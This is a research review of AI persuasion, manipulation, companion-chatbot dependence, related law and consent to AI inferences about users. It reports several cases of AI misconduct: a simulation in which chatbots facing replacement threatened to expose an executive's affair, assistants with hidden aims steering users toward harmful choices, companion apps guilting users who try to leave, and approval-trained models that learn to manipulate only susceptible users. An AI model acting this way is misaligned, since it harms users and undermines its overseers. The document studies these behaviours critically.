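The best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were also given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The same facts did not detectably make human debaters more persuasive.

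That result compares a machine with a person, though. Measuring the effect of the personal facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a significant difference, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, changed it to 0.07 after finding a calculation error. They estimate that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, but the range of plausible values runs from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The experiment was too small to show whether personalisation helped.

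Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in several ways, such as giving the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in different moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction.

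Smaller studies disagree too. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, describe their own experiment, in which tailoring political messages to demographic traits made no difference, though they expected later work to find some benefit. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of AI-written donation appeals, and personalisation helped in only one of them.

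| Study | What the AI had to work with | Gain over the same kind of AI without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Significantly more influence |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic traits | None |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six personal facts | Odds 48.7% higher, possibly by chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with personal facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
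| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | The reader's demographic group | Higher donations in one study of two |
| Moore and colleagues, strict program | Everything the target knew and valued | 65% of games won instead of 6% |
| Moore and colleagues, people's own views | Answers to a short survey | 94% of games won instead of 43% |

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers designed their studies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. In a fourth, which had an unpersonalised control group, it was ineffective. The last row of the table is based on only 41 games, and the difference is no longer significant when the researchers relax their rules for excluding data.

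The quality of the information may also matter. A person's age and party reveal little about what would change her mind, whereas the MindGames persuader learned exactly which facts the target lacked. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues' models were given people's own reasons and still gained almost nothing. A better explanation may be that a strong argument about a public issue works on most people, while in the game the right thing to say depended entirely on the target. Family life, which none of these trials studied, is probably more like the game. A remark about their late grandmother might move Jonas and mean nothing to anyone else.

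They also measured opinions more often than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that effects on the two were not correlated. In one of its studies, supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise cites experiments in which an AI's emotional style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. The claim that a better user model makes manipulation more effective is therefore weakly supported for political opinions and largely untested for decisions like whether to stay in a conversation.

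More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A system that makes many claims because they persuade, whether or not they are true, is manipulative by Klenk's standard, even if it has no insight into anyone's mind.

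### Hidden aims and what training rewards

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI better at changing what people believe or do. They had 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India either discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. They gave two versions of the model a hidden goal, instructing one to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency and the other not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's contained at least one such tactic. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to be less persuasive, perhaps because people noticed the appeals.

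The study can't isolate the effect of the hidden goal, because both versions had one. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included a neutral assistant for comparison. Their 233 participants imagined making a purchase or dealing with an emotional problem such as a conflict, rated four options, talked to an assistant and rated the options again. One assistant tried to help, a second secretly aimed to steer participants to a harmful option, and a third had the same aim but was also given established psychological tactics.

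In the emotional scenarios, where the harmful options included withdrawing and blaming oneself, people moved to a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the secret aim alone and 41.5% with the tactics added. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative assistants, while the paper gives two different figures for the neutral one, 28% and 36%. Few people noticed the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, 86% of those who talked to the assistant with only a secret aim found it helpful, almost the same as for the neutral assistant, and 8% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive.

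The scenarios were imaginary, and people might be more careful when their own money or brother is involved. But the comparison suggests that most of the harm comes from the hidden aim, and a company can give a system such an aim without knowing any psychology.

Some companies have a motive to manipulate users. De Freitas summarises an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation. They made users feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something if they left, or described physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. The audit doesn't show that anyone at the companies deliberately wrote the tactics, but a business that earns more when people stay has little incentive to remove them.

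Training on user approval can produce a similar result with no bad intentions at all. Suppose 2% of users approve of a manipulative reply 90% of the time, while everyone else approves of it only 40% of the time. All users approve of a plain reply 70% of the time. The average approval is then

Plain reply for everyone: 0.70

Manipulative reply for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.41

Manipulative reply for the 2% only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.704

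Training that maximises approval will favour manipulating only the susceptible users, provided the system can identify them. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported that models they had trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the susceptible ones, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with the rest.

This is the best argument for linking theory of mind to manipulation. A user model may add little to a system's power over the average person, but it lets the system choose whom to manipulate. It also makes the manipulation hard to detect, since average approval in the example rises by less than half a percentage point. For the same reason, if a trial with thousands of participants finds that personalisation has a small average effect, that offers only limited reassurance about the few who are lonely or desperate.

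The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that better theory of mind makes AI more dangerous when developers reward engagement or approval. Sycophantic advice is an everyday example of what such rewards can produce. If developers instead reward finishing the user's task, the assistant could use the same ability to infer that Mara is tired and that the note is good enough to send.

### Wording a message to move Jonas

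Limiting AI to supporting human interaction removes some of this risk to users but creates another for the people they deal with. Suppose Mara asks an assistant for a message that will get Jonas to come to dinner. The assistant has learned from Mara's account that Jonas feels guilty about their grandmother, so it drafts, "Gran always said you'd be the one to drift away." The sentence is true and Mara approves it, but it gets Jonas to come by exploiting his guilt.

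If Mara asked for something to make Jonas feel guilty, she manipulated him and used the assistant to do it. If she asked only for something that would work and sent the draft without much thought, responsibility is harder to assign, because she didn't choose the tactic and the assistant may have no intentions. On Klenk's account, both can still be at fault, since neither cared whether the sentence gave Jonas a reason to come. The company may share the blame if it trained the assistant to produce messages that get results and never checked how they do it. Huq and colleagues found that people who use suggested messages tend to send them unchanged, so people can easily end up in Mara's position.

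The assistant could also manipulate Jonas through Mara. Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. Similarly, an assistant designed to gain users might persuade Mara that she and Jonas need a shared account to sort out their differences. Jonas would then get an invitation from his sister, whom he trusts far more than an advertisement.

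There is little experimental evidence on how well AI helps people manipulate someone they know. Akbulut and colleagues studied AI only as the manipulator, not as a tool for influencing someone else. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* is closer because it tested donation appeals written by an AI. These generally outperformed appeals written by people, but messages tailored to the wrong kind of reader consistently did worse than generic ones. An assistant that relied on Mara's belief that Jonas was ignoring her could therefore write a message that was manipulative and less effective than a simple question.

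### Whether disclosure helps

Telling people when AI is involved, an obvious remedy, doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a study titled "Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects". In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards their opponent's view, though they may have guessed it was an AI because its arguments were good.

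*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares hidden and open persuasion more directly. For eight weeks, an assistant slipped arguments about universal basic income into conversations about other things. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, an assistant argued openly about a policy in a single conversation, which moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The experiments differed in more than secrecy, because the hidden arguments had to wait for a suitable opening and only 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems. Still, the result should reassure people who fear that an assistant could quietly change their politics, and it suggests that openness alone is weak protection against persuasion.

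A label saying that AI helped to write a message also wouldn't tell Jonas what he would most want to know, which is that the assistant mentioned their grandmother to make him feel guilty. He might find a labelled note less warm, as Rubin and Perry's readers did, and still feel the guilt. Alan Strudler says that manipulation changes behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Mara could test for this by asking whether the message would still work if Jonas had read her whole conversation with the assistant. "I wasn't sure you'd seen this, and I'd love you to come" would still work, but the line about their grandmother probably wouldn't.

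The test misses manipulation that people can see and still can't resist. Mara may know that a companion app is pleading with her to keep her online, and stay anyway because she can't bear to seem unkind. Disclosing such tactics doesn't solve the problem, so the designer has to remove them.

### Keeping research on human weakness out of training

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany (2025) wants lawmakers to control what AI learns as well as what it outputs. He would ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data, including work on framing effects (how the presentation of a choice changes people's decisions), loss aversion, herd behaviour and time pressure. He calls such limits "datarails". He argues that guardrails on a model's output have to stop every harmful reply, which is nearly impossible, whereas a model can't exploit knowledge it never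 acquired.

His opening example weakens his argument. In a simulation by Anthropic, chatbots that learned they were about to be replaced often threatened to reveal an executive's affair. A model doesn't need behavioural economics to blackmail someone, since it can learn from any crime novel that people fear exposure. Letters, advertisements and online quarrels are full of guilt trips and false urgency, so a model could learn these tactics without reading studies of them. Training on approval could also lead it to rediscover whichever tactics work.

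Sabour and colleagues found that adding psychological tactics to a hidden aim made little difference, which seems to be another objection. But they varied only the instructions, and an assistant without a list of tactics may still have learned plenty of psychology in training. The experiment therefore can't show how well a model without that knowledge would manipulate people. Adding the tactics also had somewhat larger effects on how people rated the options in the financial scenarios. To test Skladany's proposal, researchers would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with this research and one without.

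The proposal would also remove knowledge that protects people. A system that knows about framing can tell a patient that a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate mean the same thing. Manipulators could still put the research in their instructions to the model, since it is public, so the ban would probably harm honest users more than manipulators.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

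Both bans have high thresholds. The system must materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. For manipulative techniques, it must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made. Distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so a company can't escape the bans simply by saying it didn't intend any. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue over whether tactics that a system learned in training count.

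The question about Mara's childhood would almost certainly be legal. It takes up part of her evening, which isn't significant harm, and loneliness doesn't clearly count as a "specific social or economic situation". The Act's preamble says harm can accumulate over time, so an app that drew her away from her family over several months might qualify, though she would have trouble proving what caused the estrangement. Harm to a third party also counts, but the message about their grandmother would be very unlikely to meet the threshold. Mara has no obligations under the Act when she uses an assistant for purely personal purposes.

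A law with fines this large needs a threshold, or it would threaten every shop whose chatbot flatters customers. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that the law measures manipulation mainly by its outcome. They argue that the process of manipulation also wrongs people, even when it fails, and that small harms to individuals can add up across a society. If an app kept a million lonely people online for ten extra minutes one evening, it would take about 19 years of their time in total without significantly harming any of them.

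Developers can test for manipulation that falls well below the legal threshold. They could give an assistant the same finished note from two versions of Mara, one who seems lonely and one who doesn't, and compare how often it tells each that the note is ready to send. If it regularly keeps the lonely one talking, they should change what they reward, even if she rates the assistant highly.

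## Dependence on AI for company and for social skill

An assistant that never manipulates Mara could still leave her worse off. She might come to prefer its company to her brother's, or lose the skill of writing to him herself. Either would be dependence, which is reliance that no longer benefits her or that weakens an ability or relationship she needs. People often use the word for much milder reliance, so a test is useful for telling the two apart.

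### Telling dependence from reliance, attachment and habit

A person depends on a system, in the sense used here, if she would be worse off without it because she has used it. Someone who needs glasses sees badly without them, but wearing them didn't cause this, so she relies on them without depending on them. Someone who opens an app on the bus every morning has only a habit if she could stop without being worse off.

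Suppose a panel rates the messages Mara writes to Jonas on her own at 60 out of 100, and those she writes with an assistant at 80. After a year, the assistant shuts down. If her messages fall back to 60, she relied on it. If they fall to 45, she had become dependent, and if they settle at 70, she learned something from it. But her score should be compared with how she would have written after a year without the assistant, since practice alone might have brought her to 65, so the test needs a control group.

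Attachment is harder to classify. A user who grieves when a companion app closes is worse off for having used it, but the same is true of anyone who loses a friend. Her grief is evidence of dependence if the app has also left her with fewer people to turn to or less able to cope alone. The test also misses people who keep using a system they would be better off without, so the definition includes reliance that no longer benefits the person.

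Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, draw similar distinctions for companion chatbots. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They record harm separately to check whether it occurs together with overreliance. From earlier research they compiled 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified, and 35 kinds of harm, such as loss of confidence in one's own judgement. They looked for these behaviours and harms in 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika.

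At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, while signs of harm appeared in 10.5%. The higher figure exaggerates the problem. Telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a real companion made up 62% of all instances, and Nguyen and colleagues say that intimacy with an AI needn't be harmful. One user met the description of treating a chatbot as a real companion by asking about its "life as a spy". It is more worrying that five conversations contained 61% of all the messages with signs of harm, because an average would hide this concentration.

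### Varying how much a chatbot acts like a friend

Conversation records can't show how a chatbot affects people, since people who are already lonely may talk to it more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the best experiment on this question, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that presents an AI as a friend or partner. In their model, it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

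The researchers altered the model, Llama-3.1-70B, from the inside. Using nearly 16,000 training examples that contrasted a friend-like reply with a formal one, they found a list of numbers, v, that made friend-like replies more likely when they added it to the model's internal state, h, partway through processing:

h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the dose. The trials used five values: −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0 (unaltered), 0.5 and 1 (most friend-like). In a preliminary study with 297 people, higher values made the model seem more relationship-seeking, with very little loss of coherence. This method also largely keeps users from changing the dose. When a simulated user asked for a different manner, the altered model hardly changed, while models that had only written instructions about their manner often switched.

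In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a kind of topic (personal matters or government policy) and a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The table compares the two friend-like doses with the two cold doses in the four-week trial. All measures except health run from 0 to 100.

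| Measure | Friend-like minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +11 in the first session | Fell to +4 by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Stable |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Sadness rose, faster with friend-like models |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Feeling understood fell, faster with friend-like models |
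| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | Rose for personal topics relative to political ones |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference | Measured before and after |

Over time, participants liked the friend-like models less and the cold ones more. Yet they also came to miss the friend-like models more, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues compare with milder forms of addiction. Across all models, from cold to friend-like, 23% of participants liked their model less over time and missed it more. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people could show this combination by chance if the two trends were unrelated. Comparing the models is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a friend-like model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed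 personal matters with a friend-like model instead of politics with a cold one.

The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so some of it was probably a reaction to the ending. The researchers then told them that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. In all, 44% accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single session. But on average, participants didn't say goodbye to the friend-like models significantly more often than to the cold ones.

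Friend-like models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage also faded. Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing showed no benefit after four weeks. People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy. However, they were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, so the difference may be due to a benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from discussing personal matters.

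People in the trial therefore wanted more of something that did them no measurable good, which fits the part of the definition about reliance without benefit. The trial doesn't show that having used the model made anyone worse off without it, because the researchers didn't measure how people fared after losing it. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, values slightly outside the range used in the trials. Participants with friend-like models therefore probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and the results can't separate the effects of the two.

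The most important finding for companies may be that attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, because the most friend-like model put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale and found that relationship-seeking was increasing, with the median 2025 model at about 0.28. A developer who adjusts a chatbot's manner to what people like best after one conversation will therefore tend to end up near the level of relationship-seeking that makes them most attached.

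### Knowing the user and acting like a friend

Access to earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, although they did notice it. They rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some signs of a relationship but mostly made no difference. Memory moved people's view of the model from "tool" towards "friend" by 3 points, compared with 14 points for relationship-seeking. Friend-like models without any memory also seemed much more personalised than cold ones, so a warm manner can make people feel known.

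A second trial supports the same conclusion. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third's received neither. People in all three groups felt closer to the model each day, and personalisation didn't increase that closeness.

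Simulated friendship and knowledge of the user therefore seem to cause attachment separately, and the friendship seems to have the stronger effect. This weakens one objection to emulation. A designer could let an assistant infer that Mara is hurt without letting it claim to have missed her, and on this evidence the claim is riskier than the inference. But a summary of old conversations is a crude model of the user. Neither trial tested a system that was better at working out what its users believed or felt, and such a system might well make people more attached.

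Memory may have other effects too. In the five-day trial, people whose model remembered them increased their rate of disclosing personal details faster and accepted more of its plausible suggestions, although the researchers hadn't planned those analyses. By the end, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group showed no such decline for friends and experts. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues suggest that a model reciting facts from a form seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but this is a guess. Everyone in the trial used an AI, so the trial can't show how people's comfort would have changed without one.

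Some of the attachment also comes from users themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of companion apps talked to a plain chatbot once a week for a month. From the third week, their perceptions of it began to converge on their perceptions of their own companions. In Kirk and colleagues' study, sadness at the week's end also rose among participants who had cold models. Removing every friend-like phrase will probably reduce attachment without preventing it.

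### Whether companions help, and what AI replaces

Other studies report more benefit. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students who weren't given the app. Kirk and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, so both findings may be right. An app designed to improve wellbeing may do so even if a friendly general-purpose chatbot doesn't.

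Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had formed romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Participants described better wellbeing, fewer symptoms of mental illness and new social skills. Some had gained the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit and said it left them less interested in human partners, so a companion can teach someone social skills while reducing their desire to use them.

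In the Reddit posts analysed in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), people valued being able to talk to AI at any hour without being judged or burdening anyone. Others in the same communities worried about dependency. Such accounts explain why people turn to AI, but they can't establish whether a companion improves wellbeing or replaces other people. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own interviews with companion users.

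Observational studies that follow people over time have a related problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, through it, lower wellbeing. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a long-running experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness and emotional dependence. As in Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, other changes in people's lives could explain both findings.

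Randomly assigning people to give up AI avoids this problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in their browsers. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, equivalent to an average person moving from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also met more people in person, and the time they spent working didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, those who answered a follow-up survey were still less lonely.

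This is the best evidence so far that AI displaces human contact, even though 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some explained that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to the AI. Without AI, Mara might likewise have asked a cousin how to word her note and learned that Jonas was short of money. A tool meant to support human interaction can therefore reduce it by being easier to ask than a person.

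The effect was small, though, and 42% of the written answers described little or no change in people's social lives. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. They didn't meet the test for dependence, since losing the assistant left them slightly better off. The effect on loneliness was greater among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer but didn't vary with daily use, which suggests that long-established routines matter more than time spent each day.

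AI can also make people less satisfied with the company they still have. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that one conversation with a sycophantic AI could make people less willing to repair a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral AI. Users of the sycophantic AI came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrowing gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

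In a separate study of 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that being understood by a friend, relative or partner would take more effort, and feel less need to discuss the problem further. Both effects were small, but Mara could plausibly become dependent on AI in this way. She could keep seeing Jonas every month but find him harder work each time because he sometimes disagrees with her.

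### Whether help with messages weakens the ability

Tools can improve or weaken social skill. An assistant that writes Mara's apologies might leave her unable to write one herself, or she might learn from its examples. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure what people can do after the tool is taken away, and few have done this.

The clearest case for training is Noora, a program that presents autistic people with statements calling for an empathetic response and comments on their answers. In a trial described by Stanford University (2025), 30 participants either used Noora for four weeks, doing ten exercises each weekday, or were in a waiting group that received nothing. The researchers recorded participants' conversations with people before and after. According to PsyPost, Noora users gave appropriate empathetic responses 17% of the time beforehand and 51% afterwards, while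 the waiting group hardly changed. This is a large gain in unaided conversation, though the trial was very small. Raters had to decide what counted as appropriate, so the score partly measures how well autistic people learned other people's conventions.

The coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues also tested people without live help, because the AI coach commented only between conversations. Of those it coached, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who watched two videos lasting 92 seconds in total and 2.9% of those who only practised. The videos worked about as well as the coach against one common fault, giving advice nobody asked for. The later conversations took place in the same session, with simulated partners, so the experiment shows quick learning but not whether it lasts.

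Practice without feedback may even do harm. In the study of novice counsellors, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, those who practised on simulated patients without feedback became less empathetic over a 75-minute session, and feedback prevented the decline. The paper suggests that counsellors adjust to what they see in the patient. If a simulated patient reacts the same way whether or not the counsellor shows empathy, the counsellor learns that empathy makes no difference. Mara could learn the same thing by rehearsing with a simulated Jonas who forgives everything.

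None of these tools writes the user's messages, and tools that do are more likely to weaken social skill. The trial of HAILEY measured only replies that volunteers wrote while they had the tool, so it can't show how they would have written after losing it. The closest evidence comes from tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and gave up more readily. Liu suggests that they had come to expect instant answers.

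Unlike a maths problem, an apology has no answer key, and people can still learn from the other person's reaction when they use the tool. But giving up early may matter even more with people than with maths. Someone used to getting a good draft in seconds may abandon a difficult letter to her brother after two clumsy attempts.

Interviews suggest that some people outgrow AI's help. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), participants who found AI useful in their relationships tended to use it less over time, partly because they felt they could now communicate well on their own. About half of participants saw little or no effect on their relationships. The young adults in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) wanted AI to help them practise and then withdraw as they improved, and one proposed that it stop answering when she kept asking the same question. Such a design makes sense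 for people who want to learn, but a company that earns money from use has little reason to build it.

The claim that AI drafting erodes social skill is reasonable but unproven. There is better evidence that AI coaching builds it, though mostly over short periods. An experiment that no one has yet run could test both claims. Researchers would randomly give people a drafting tool, a coach or nothing for several months, then remove both tools and have everyone write to someone they had really hurt. The recipients would judge the letters. If the drafting group did worse than the group given nothing, that would indicate dependence.

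### What the law requires of companion chatbots

Legislators have concentrated on AI companionship and done little about social skill. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a person, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

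California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

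These duties deal with emergencies and with users mistaking software for a person. They do much less about dependence, since most of Kirk and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to software and still missed it. New York's definition of a companion also fits the evidence badly. It covers only systems that retain information about the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. A very friendly chatbot with no memory would fall outside it, although friendliness increased attachment far more than memory did.

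In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive services. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction. It also required them to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers can't do this without modelling users' minds, so rules meant to protect people from emotionally capable AI would require companies to build more of it.

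Nguyen and colleagues offer a partial way round this by having software look for behaviour in the text, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot, without guessing at the mental state behind it. In their tests, open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. But one message in five in those tests was a real example, and such messages are much rarer in ordinary use. Seeking comfort from the chatbot appeared in 1.4% of the users' messages. Suppose a detector catches 78% of these and wrongly flags 5.4% of the rest, which is roughly what the best score for this behaviour implies. In 10,000 messages:

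Correct flags: 140 × 0.78 ≈ 109

False flags: 9,860 × 0.054 ≈ 532

About five flags in six would be wrong. The true proportion may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples, but a company that intervened at every flag would still bother many people who were fine. The detectors also failed completely on the two rarest behaviours, compulsive return to the chatbot and feeling no need to talk to others, which are among the closest to dependence. Even a perfect detector would analyse only what a user types, so it couldn't show whether she had stopped ringing her brother or how she would manage if the app closed.

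Regulators could avoid most of these problems by testing the chatbot instead of the user. Kirk and colleagues scored the relationship-seeking of 100 models by giving each the same 100 prompts, without observing any customers. Regulators could use the same method to enforce a limit on simulated emotion or a ban on emotional appeals when users say goodbye. Such rules wouldn't identify the few people in serious trouble, so duties to respond to suicidal statements would still be necessary. But they would reduce a likely cause of dependence without requiring companies to record how lonely their users are.

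## Consent to having one's mind inferred

Testing chatbots instead of their users spares Mara some surveillance, but a useful assistant will still infer that she is hurt. She agreed to show it a draft, but it is less clear that she agreed to let it infer how she feels. Jonas did not agree to any of this.

### What valid consent requires

Most accounts of valid consent require that a person be informed about what she is agreeing to, understand it, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw later. Mara can meet all four conditions for the words she types, but much less easily for what a system infers from them.

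The first problem with consent is that users lack the information to give it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes an "inference gap" between what users disclose and what a system can derive from it. Privacy notices mostly describe what a company collects, stores and shares. They don't explain that a conversation about poor sleep or stress at work could reveal someone's psychiatric history, income or medication. Companies would struggle to write a better notice in advance, because what a model can infer about a user depends on what that user later tells it.

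Even users who have the information may not understand what it means for them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that request alone, the model can infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. The researchers built a tool that draws such inferences from people's ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated their comfort with 215 inferences about themselves. The average was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

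Participants' comfort with an inference depended on how surprising it was as well as on its content. Inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising had an average comfort rating of 3.17, while those they found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. When the tool inferred that one participant might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected her earlier conversations to reveal it, so she could hardly have agreed to it beforehand. The participants were unusually familiar with AI, so other users might be surprised more often.

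Mara can refuse the assistant's inferences about her only by not using it, since her wording carries the information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that infers from a loan customer's name and address that she is a woman in a small town. It calls this an information flow that she "did not initiate and could not have refused". One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants accepted the loss of privacy because help with emails mattered more to them. Someone who could write the emails unaided has a real choice about this, but an employee whose firm requires the assistant does not.

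A person's ability to withdraw consent depends on where the inference is held. Mara can delete a conversation, but if the assistant has stored a note that she needs gentle wording, that note may remain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people can't ask a company to correct an inference they can't see, and that the company can't correct one it can't find. A stored note is easy to find. An inference that exists only in a model's internal state is harder to locate, but it usually lasts no longer than the conversation.

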